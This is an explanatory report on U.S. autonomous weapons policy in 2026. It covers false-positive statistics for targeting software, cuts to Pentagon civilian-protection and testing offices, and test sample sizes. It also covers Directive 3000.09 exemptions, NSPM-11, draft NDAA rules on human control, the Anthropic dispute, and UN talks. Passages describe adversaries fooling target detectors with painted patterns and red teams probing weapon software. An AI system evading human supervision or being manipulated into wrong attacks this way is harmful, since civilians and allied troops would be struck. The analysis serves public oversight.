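| Avoid places on a no-strike list | Possible, with the list as it stood at launch |
| Stay within an area, a time limit and a target type | Possible, if the drone knows where it is |
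| Look again before impact | Limited to what the software can recognise |
| Weigh newly arrived civilians against the target's military value | Not possible beyond fixed rules, such as "abort if anyone is within 30 metres" |
| Call off the attack because of new information from elsewhere | Not possible |

Jamming that cuts a drone's radio link often disrupts its satellite positioning too, and a drone that is 2 kilometres off course may search outside its permitted area without detecting the error.

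Limits on time and area work by reducing the number of civilian objects that the software has a chance to misjudge. If *n* civilian vehicles pass in front of the sensor and the software judges each one independently, then

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − specificity^n

Take software with a specificity of 99 per cent, watching a road on which 100 civilian vehicles pass each hour and no military ones.

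| Time on watch | Civilian vehicles examined | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17 | 16% |
| 1 hour | 100 | 63% |
| 6 hours | 600 | 99.8% |

A munition that attacks the first vehicle it flags as a target would almost certainly hit a civilian one within six hours. Cutting the search to ten minutes would reduce this risk more than a modest improvement in the software. Even at 99.5 per cent specificity, an hour of searching carries a 39 per cent chance of a false positive. Over open sea with no civilian ships, the same munition could search all day without endangering one. The risk also depends on the permitted type of target, because few civilian objects emit signals like an air-defence radar's, but many look like a military truck.

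### The Pentagon's civilian-protection offices

After the Kabul strike, the Biden administration built up a staff to help commanders with such precautions. Under a plan from August 2022, it put specialists in the commands that run operations and created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress wrote into law. The specialists mapped where civilians lived and worked, assessed whether any were present and suggested ways to strike that were less dangerous to them.

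Press reports in March 2025 described plans under Hegseth to close these offices. By the start of the war with Iran, the Pentagon had cut several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Central Command's team from ten people to one, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine without being mandatory. The officials blamed the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning.

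At five minutes per target, Central Command's original team of ten could have checked the first day's targets in little more than one long shift, while one person would have needed two working weeks. It is uncertain whether a check would have saved the school, and the officials did not claim that it would. To an outsider, a check seems fairly likely to have worked, because the school operated openly and archived copies of its website placed it next to the Guard compound.

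Changes in policy are harder to document than cuts in staff. In September 2026 Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. As DeCamp quotes it, the resolution accuses him of trying to repeal civilian-protection requirements that Congress had enacted, removing the most senior military lawyers and taking civilian protection out of the National Defense Strategy. The House has made no finding on these accusations. The April 2026 targeting doctrine does contain new material on reducing civilian harm, and Central Command held a symposium on the subject in October, but neither replaces the people who used to review targets.

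### Records that would allow a comparison

To learn whether autonomous weapons harm more or fewer civilians than human-directed ones, an armed force would have to record who or what first proposed each target, who approved it and how long they spent reviewing it. It would also have to record the software version and settings, the last image before impact, and when the link failed or an abort rule took effect. Most of these data already pass through the weapon or the headquarters software, so keeping them should cost little compared with the weapons.

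The comparison also requires an accurate count of the harm. Video from above rarely shows who was inside a building, so a force that relies on its own cameras will undercount. Airwars and similar groups can learn victims' names and ages from local sources, but they can't see the strike logs. An investigator with access to both could match victims to strikes. The force would also have to publish the number of strikes of each kind, including those that harmed nobody, because ten harmful strikes out of 100 is a much higher rate than ten out of 10,000.

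A fair comparison also needs similar targets and a large sample. Autonomous weapons would look safe if commanders used them only at sea. If human-directed strikes on comparable targets harmed civilians 2 per cent of the time and autonomous ones 1 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 strikes of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran within about three months. A large war can therefore produce enough strikes for such a study, at least of decision-support software, if someone keeps and releases the records.

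## How autonomous weapons are tested

Testers try to find errors on a range or in computer simulations before a weapon attacks the wrong people in combat. Directive 3000.09 requires the weapon to work as commanders and operators expect, in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.

Testing whether operators can predict what a drone will do means testing the crew as well as the machine. Testers could ask a crew to write down what the drone will do in 50 situations, then run those situations and count the wrong predictions. A drone that always circles when it loses its communications link may be working as its engineers intended, but a crew that expects it to fly home will plan badly.

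Realistic test conditions include bad weather, jamming and, most importantly, objects the weapon should not attack. Software that flags every vehicle as a target would get a perfect score on a range that contains only tanks, so the test would not reveal that it also flags civilian vehicles.

### From simulation to operational trial

Engineers usually test the software alone first, in a simulator that can run thousands of missions overnight. They then connect the drone's real computer to the simulator and feed it artificial sensor data, which exposes timing and wiring faults. Flight tests follow, often on an older aircraft first. The aircraft releases a real weapon in live-fire tests, and ordinary crews use the whole system in operational trials, under conditions as close to war as the test range allows.

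| Stage | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors in logic, over many missions | Anything the programmers left out |
| Real computer in a simulator | Slow or conflicting commands | Real sensor noise, vibration, heat |
| Flight | Handling, navigation, radio links | Weapon faults, enemy action |
| Live fire | Whether the weapon releases and hits | Rare errors, because shots are few |
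| Operational trial | Mistakes by crews, clashes with other systems | Surprises from a real enemy |

The Air Force has overlapped these stages for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), ordering production before it had announced any missile shots. Overlap saves time, but faults found late have to be fixed in jets already built. That is tolerable when the fault is in software but expensive when it is in a part such as the wing.

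The Pentagon also uses contests to decide what to buy. Vector's entry came fourth among the long-range strike drones in the second "Gauntlet" of the Drone Dominance Program, which earned the company an award for 5,000 drones, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. A contest like this can show which drone did best at that event, but it can't show how often a drone attacks the wrong target unless the organisers place objects on the range that it should not attack and fly enough attacks to estimate an error rate.

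### How many trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a weapon fails with the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

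Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the upper 95 per cent bound on the failure rate. The table gives exact values, which differ noticeably from 3/*n* only when *n* is small.

| Trials, all without failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
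| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row roughly matches the public record of CCA missile shots, with one announced launch in July and another in November. Two successes provide very little evidence about reliability, and the Air Force designed the launches to check other things, so the 78 per cent figure does not mean that the jets fail that often.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials if one fails. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 13 failures across the more than 13,000 targets that the United States struck in Iran.

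No air force will fire 3,000 missiles to find this out, because each one costs around a million dollars. Testers can learn most of it for less money by testing the launch and the software separately. They need only a few dozen launches to check whether a missile leaves the rail cleanly. They can check whether the software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher without firing anything, since one flight over a busy road can supply hundreds of vehicles.

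The bound holds only if the trials are independent. Three thousand video frames of one truck are much closer to one trial than to 3,000. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across the conditions the testers chose. If 150 of 3,000 trials without a failure took place in snow, the weapon's failure rate in snow could still be 2 per cent.

### How far simulation can help

A computer can run a million missions, so the obvious answer to a shortage of live trials is to simulate them. After a million clean runs, the bound is three in a million. But it applies only to failures that can happen inside the simulation. The real failure rate is the sum of two parts:

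real rate = rate of failures the simulation can reproduce + rate of failures it can't

More simulation runs reduce only the uncertainty about the first term, not the second. If glare off wet asphalt confuses the real camera once in 200 attacks, but nobody modelled wet asphalt, a billion runs won't reveal the problem. The Air Force had a mild version of this problem when its planning simulator couldn't fully represent weather. Artificial images have a similar limit, and they helped the infrared detectors less than real local images did.

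The best way to find out how far to trust a simulator is to predict the results of live flights with it beforehand, then compare the predictions with what happened. After 50 good predictions over desert, engineers can reasonably use it to estimate the results of desert flights they never made, but they would be guessing if they used it for a forest.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the Pentagon's testing policies against good practice in December 2025. GAO looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, collecting users' feedback in each round, and using "digital twins", computer models kept matched to a particular real system. The policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. The policies for software and urgent purchases were somewhat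 better. GAO reported that the Pentagon agreed fully with seven of its 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one.

### Why good results go out of date

The calculations so far apply only if the weapon in the field is the same as the one tested. A CCA's mission software is separate from its airframe, so the next software update may make the aircraft different from the version that was tested.

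If a team runs 100 live trials of each software version and a new version arrives every two months, collecting 3,000 trials takes five years and spans 30 versions. If only trials of the current version count, the bound never drops below 3 per cent. Older trials keep some value, though, because most of the code stays the same. Directive 3000.09 asks for *regression testing*, in which engineers rerun earlier tests after a change to check that nothing important has got worse. They can replay recorded sensor data through the new version cheaply, but that version might have flown a different path, and the recording doesn't contain the sensor data it would have collected there.

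A system that tests well in one region can perform worse in another, even with the same code. For example, a detector might wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of civilian vehicles on open desert roads and 3 per cent of those under trees. Its overall error rate would be about 0.25 per cent in a region where 95 per cent of the roads are open desert and the rest run under trees. In a region where 80 per cent of the roads run under trees, the rate would be about 2.4 per cent, or about ten times as high.

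An adaptive enemy undermines the statistics more than either of these. The 3/*n* bound treats failures as random, but an enemy looks for them. If a certain painted pattern makes the software ignore a launcher, the pattern might occur by chance once in 10,000 trials, so 3,000 trials would probably not include it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every launcher.

Random trials can't show how easily an enemy could make a weapon fail, so testers need a *red team*, a group that tries to do so. A useful red team would know how the software works, see the results of each attempt and try again, as an enemy with captured drones would. It would report how much time and effort it needed to make the weapon fail, which is less tidy than a failure rate but more relevant.

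### Failures in tests of drones and boats

Autonomous boats have produced some of the better-documented failures. Reuters reported that in a test off California in the summer of 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, another hit its side and vaulted over the deck. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris after the collision. The company declined to discuss it but stood by the safety of its product.

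The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 on several problems at Anduril, which makes the FQ-44A. More than a dozen of its drone boats had failed during a Navy exercise off California that May. A mechanical fault had damaged the engine of its uncrewed jet in a ground test, and a trial of its counter-drone interceptor had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril said such setbacks are typical of weapons development and were not signs of fundamental flaws.

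That answer is partly right. Engineers test systems to make them fail, and a company that reported no failures would be more worrying than one that reported several. Nobody has published how many trials went well, so the failure rate can't be calculated from a list of failures. But the answer excuses a fault only if someone then fixes it and tests again, and the count of trials without a failure has to restart after each fix.

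The collision is the more instructive case because it involved two boats. The stalled boat, a nuisance by itself, became dangerous because another vehicle didn't recognise it as an obstacle or didn't get the order to stop. Testing the boats one at a time would not have shown this. The number of pairs that can interfere with each other also grows much faster than the number of vehicles, from 45 pairs among ten boats to 4,950 among 100.

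### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Manufacturers and the armed services run most tests, and both want the weapon to pass. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess weapons independently, after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Military Times reported that the office had 82 civilians before the order, while Breaking Defense's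 *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites GAO's figures of 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled.

GAO's audit *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee testing. Staff took on more programs, some in fields they didn't know. Stopping one support contract cut them off from test data for about two months.

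The office has since regained some of the positions it lost, and had 45 civilian positions by January 2026, according to GAO. Its air warfare section went from 14 positions to four, then back to six. The number of weapons programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, with some leaving the list for ordinary reasons such as completed tests or cancellation. There are still more programs per civilian position than before, about 3.8 compared with between 2.1 and 3.2, depending on which count of the earlier staff is right.

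Fast-track programs seem to get the least coverage. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services prototype or field new equipment within about five years by skipping some of the usual steps. Only 15 of roughly 110 of these programs were on the office's list in February 2026, and its staff worried that the services could use the route to avoid tests that the law requires, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The staff also reported a gap in expertise on electronic warfare. This matters for autonomous drones because jamming is the main reason to make them autonomous, and a good test has to include it.

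All of this is evidence of risk, but GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught, as Military Times points out. GAO's figures also cover every kind of weapon, from submarines to missiles.

Weapons testing has become harder for outsiders to check. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon's testing office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its public website, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The members also complained that the Pentagon had carried out none of GAO's 13 recommendations from December. A defense official said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern is reasonable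 for new reports but weak for old ones, which had been public for years and which any serious adversary has surely saved.

### What GAO found about responsible AI

The Pentagon also has a policy specifically on testing and monitoring AI, which it calls Responsible AI. A 2021 memorandum sets out six "tenets" for it, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. On 14 October 2026 GAO published a study of how well the department follows them. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February, including automatic target recognition and AI agents.

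*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ, describes a GAO survey of ten parts of the Pentagon about one selected project each. Six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said the system's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage.

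The six who had identified risks are probably the least worrying of these, since every weapon has operational risks and these teams had at least looked for them. The four projects with unaligned requirements are more worrying, because testers normally check a system against its written requirements. If the requirements omit monitoring or false positives, a system can pass without anyone having measured them. A "don't know" answer is ambiguous, because an official on a young project may not know yet.

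Ten projects are too few to show how common any of this is. If GAO had drawn them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent, but GAO selected them, so even that range doesn't apply. The survey does show that some Pentagon AI projects go forward without requirements that match the department's own tenets. The tenets are not binding rules. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR.

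GAO's findings about the office in charge are firmer because they don't depend on a sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete, and the working council meant to sort out problems had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that four parts of the department said they had difficulties during that gap that joint work could have eased. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

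### Whether delay costs more lives than it saves

Hegseth has defended the faster approach. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. In January 2026 he argued that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

Soldiers do die for lack of equipment that is still in testing, so the lives lost to delay should be weighed against the lives that testing would save. In a hypothetical case, a new counter-drone system would save two lives a month, so three more months of testing would lead to six deaths that the system could have prevented. If the tests have a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that would kill 30 people, they would save three lives on average, and the commander should field the system now. If the chance is 40 per cent, they would save 12, and the commander should wait. This comparison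 gives different results for a jammer and for a munition that picks its own targets.

There are two reasons not to apply it broadly. The soldiers who gain from early fielding are usually on the side that makes the decision, while those who die from a targeting error may be foreign civilians, whose deaths decision-makers can easily overlook. Testing also doesn't seem to be the main cause of delays. The average time to deliver a major weapon has grown to more than 12 years, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*, which summarises GAO's July 2026 assessment. Of eight fast-track programs that GAO examined closely, seven relied on immature technology. Skipping a test doesn't make such technology work, and an early test might have kept it out of the program.

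Commanders could also field an autonomous drone in stages, rather than waiting for 3,000 error-free trials or using it everywhere at once. They could start where its errors would do the least harm, such as over open sea or with a person approving every attack, and log what the software would have done by itself. Five hundred independent decisions without an error would lower the upper bound on the error rate to 0.6 per cent for those conditions, at little extra cost.

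The logs help only if somebody acts on them, however, and nobody fixed the Patriot's identification system after its poor results in training.

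## Rules on human control in the United States and at the United Nations

In the United States, a few senior Pentagon officials decide whether an autonomous weapon has performed well enough in tests to be used in war. Their authority comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can change itself. In 2026 the president ordered a new version, while senators drafted a law that would make parts of the current one harder to change. Diplomats in Geneva were also trying to agree on international rules.

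### Which weapons need senior review

The U.S. Department of Defense normally requires an autonomous weapon to be approved twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Three officials make each decision. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both.

| Stage | Third official | Main points the three must verify |
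|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for research and engineering | The design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets. Test plans and a preliminary legal review exist. |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Tests under realistic conditions have assessed reliability, including against enemy action. Engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. Training, monitoring and a full legal review are in place. |

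Both reviews also check that any AI in the weapon is consistent with the department's responsible-AI strategy, but four of the ten projects in GAO's survey had requirements that did not match the strategy's tenets.

"Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use, no matter how the Pentagon bought it. A service therefore can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon a prototype if troops use it in war. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding.

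A new version of an approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what officials approved. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which matters for aircraft whose software changes often, because several updates that each look minor might together produce a weapon that behaves quite differently. Comparing each version with the last one that passed senior review, instead of the version just before it, would reveal the accumulated change.

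### Exemptions and the waiver

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review if they have no autonomous mode. Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt. The first defends a base with people in it, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle one by one. The second defends deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. An operator must supervise both of these kinds, and they may select only equipment (*materiel*) as targets. The third uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

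The exemption for defending bases is reasonable because an incoming missile leaves no time for a careful decision. But a Patriot battery protecting an air base in automatic mode would fit the exemption well, and the Patriot has one of the best-documented friendly-fire records of any automated weapon. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, so the exemption removes one of several safeguards.

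In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who carry out the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or put a time limit on the waiver, and in wartime almost any promising weapon could qualify. The waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the armed service that owns the weapon must still test it and have lawyers examine it.

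### Two cases

A CCA that attacks only enemy fighters that its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. If the Air Force added a mode for attacking any enemy fighter inside a box on the map, the whole system would need senior review, even if crews rarely used that mode.

The directive's defensive exemptions might cover some uses of CCAs. If a CCA could shoot down missiles aimed at the F-22 without first asking for approval, software would be selecting the targets. This use would probably still be exempt from senior review, because the F-22 has a pilot aboard, the threat is urgent and the pilot could intervene. A CCA that shot at any aircraft threatening the CCA itself might also be exempt, depending on whether a crewed fighter counts as "materiel". The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary for that term and doesn't address the question. If the exemption is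 read broadly, a CCA could choose to attack crewed aircraft without senior review, provided that someone was watching and could stop it. The Air Force's promise that CCAs won't use weapons autonomously would still forbid this, but that promise is easier to change than the directive.

Suppose a commander launches a drone to find and destroy tanks of a certain model in a valley. The drone is an autonomous weapon and needs both reviews. No exemption applies, because the drone is attacking rather than defending, and nobody supervises it once jamming cuts the link. If the three officials had approved it for open desert, sending it to a wooded region full of farm vehicles would probably require a new review. Regional commanders also need specific approval before they let a drone that was exempt as semi-autonomous choose its own targets. A drone that carried only a radar jammer could select enemy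 radars by itself without senior review.

### The update ordered in NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), giving the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordering a review of it every year after that.

No updated directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it, as it did with its April targeting doctrine. Congress may know more than the public, because the fiscal 2024 defense policy act requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

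NSPM-11 gives conflicting guidance on what the update should contain. The White House wants to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also wants rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. Read strictly, this would rule out any weapon that operators cannot communicate with after launch. The Pentagon is unlikely to read it that way, because that would also rule out many ordinary guided missiles.

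An update to the directive could help most with testing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. The 2023 text requires rigorous tests of any AI in a weapon, but it contains no test procedures, sample sizes or maximum error rates. The White House separately ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, but it left open whether officials would publish them.

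### Senator Gallego's questions

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the danger of a hasty update. In the letter, published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he argued that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. Those countries might then restrict the use of their bases and airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

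Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and how it would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that begin with a wrong recommendation from targeting software. He also asked whether, and how often, allies had been told about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. Finally, he asked who was responsible for reducing civilian harm from these weapons and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to it. He requested answers by 26 June.

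The letter gives no example of an enemy provoking an incident this way, but the idea is plausible. Researchers have fooled detectors with printed patterns, and an enemy that recovers a drone may get a copy of its software to practise on. To cause the kind of incident Gallego describes, an enemy would try to make an allied truck look like one of its own trucks. This is harder than setting up a decoy but would do far more political damage.

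The question about allies may be the easiest to act on. Three F-15Es were lost in March even though Kuwaiti forces and American jets were on the same side. A host country that doesn't know which American drones are flying, or how they behave after losing their links, can't keep its own forces out of their way or avoid shooting at them.

### What should count as an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon could also use the update to redefine which weapons need review. There are arguments for both a narrower and a broader definition. Tan describes basic disagreement about what the term means.

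The case for a narrower definition is that the current one covers weapons that have existed for decades, such as anti-radar missiles, as Lundgren and Wood pointed out. These could distract senior officials, who have limited time, from newer and less predictable weapons. But the old British definition was narrow in the wrong way. It required a machine to be clever enough to understand higher-level intent, although the legal and moral concern is whether a person chose what it attacks. The Harpy wouldn't qualify under that definition, because it only matches radar signals to a library. A CCA that turns a pilot's broad order into manoeuvres might qualify, even if the pilot chose every target.

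Bondar and Mande, by contrast, want to broaden the definition to include targeting software that can order attacks without human involvement. The current directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program used at a headquarters doesn't appear to be a weapon.

A small change might fix this. The directive already requires review when a service modifies a non-autonomous weapon to make it autonomous. The update could specify that connecting a drone to software that sends it targets without human approval is such a modification. Officials would then review the drone and the software together. Programs that only rank targets for an officer would stay outside the definition, though they would still need testing for errors. This would support Tan's view that the definitions need updating more than rebuilding.

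### The autonomous-weapons provisions in the defence bill

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. If they became law, a future defense secretary could not rewrite them as he or she could a directive. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely supportive of such weapons. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies but places conditions on them.

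The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with the existing senior review. It would make the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end an attack, with fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository.

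The effect of the supervision rule would depend on how officials interpret it. If an operator must be able to intervene throughout an attack, a drone that keeps searching for targets after losing its link would be illegal, and the rule would be stricter than the directive. If an automatic abort programmed before launch counts as a method of ending an attack, the rule would allow the same drone. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by specifying how the rule applies when a drone loses its link.

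The record-keeping rules might matter more in the long run. Nobody outside the Pentagon can currently calculate a friendly-fire rate for autonomous drones. Target-selection records that include near misses would supply much of the missing data, but they would help outside researchers only if the Pentagon released at least the totals.

The draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. That office has lost much of its staff, and the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

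The draft would forbid using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

Most of the text follows a bill by Democratic Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted as part of its starting draft. The committee also included substantial parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association notes that the final committee text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

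None of this had become law by early December. The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, but in July an attempt to begin debate in the full Senate failed by getting 50 votes, with 46 against, when it needed 60. The House passed its own version the same month by 216 votes to 212. By mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse.

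A lapse might only delay the autonomous-weapons provisions, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Reed, who co-wrote the text, is in line to chair the Senate committee. Passing the bill in December could be worse for them, since negotiators in a hurry often drop whatever is still in dispute. In either case, the president would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

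### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that sells AI to an armed force can also set limits on its use. Anthropic, whose language model was used in Maven Smart System, prohibited using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company allow all lawful uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in February. He accepted that autonomous weapons might become important for national defence, but objected that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use the model for either excluded purpose. They said the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a military tool within the law.

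The Pentagon has the stronger argument on dependence on a supplier. A commander can't plan around software that a company might withhold during a war, and voters can't remove the company's chief executive as they can a government. Anthropic has the better argument on reliability, because its engineers know how its models fail and the directive requires the military to be confident that a weapon is reliable before fielding it. "All lawful uses" would also be a weak limit, because neither American law nor the directive requires a person to approve each attack.

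OpenAI, a rival company, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon soon afterwards. The wording it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so, like "all lawful uses", it limits less than it seems to.

After Amodei's refusal, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant mainly for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on American systems. The designation limits Pentagon contractors' use of Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views.

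Two courts then issued different interim rulings. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the first designation, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. That left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts despite its win in California. Later rulings may have changed this since the spring.

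In June Trump made the Pentagon's position policy for all national-security agencies. Under his memorandum, NSPM-11, they must ensure through contracts or other means that no company can disable or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The White House allows exceptions of up to a year.

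A hidden switch that let a company turn off its software during a battle would clearly violate this policy, but a limit that both sides agreed to before the sale might not. Under a strict reading, no supplier could refuse to let its model choose targets, however poorly the model does this. Suppliers could still publish their error rates and decline to certify a product for choosing targets. The Pentagon would still make the decision, but it would find the risk harder to ignore.

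### The two-part proposal at the United Nations

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one state can block a new protocol. Existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but the states disagree about whether it is enough.

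Most proposals for new rules would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough and those designed to attack people directly. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has proposed requiring human supervision and limiting their targets, the duration, area and scale of their use, and their use near civilians.

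The ICRC's proposal would ban a drone that hunts individual soldiers but would probably still allow a Harpy-like weapon that attacks radars over open sea, with limits on where and how long it may search.

A weapon that selects military trucks is a harder case because it targets an object that nearly always has a driver inside. If the ban covered every object that contains people, it would include most vehicles and aircraft, and few armed forces would accept it. If it covered only weapons that recognise human bodies, a drone could legally kill the driver as long as its software had classified the truck. The narrower reading is easier to negotiate and would still protect soldiers on foot who are wounded or trying to surrender.

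News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN expert group agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the November conference, but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding. This left the most disputed question for the conference.

### The November review conference

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

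The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding protocol remains possible, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted in October for a UN resolution calling for an instrument.

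The figures 163 and 100 probably measure different things, because a state can vote for a non-binding General Assembly resolution and still prefer voluntary rules or a slower timetable in Geneva. The figure of 163 is better evidence of broad support for some instrument, while 100 is better evidence of how many governments were ready to press for a treaty.

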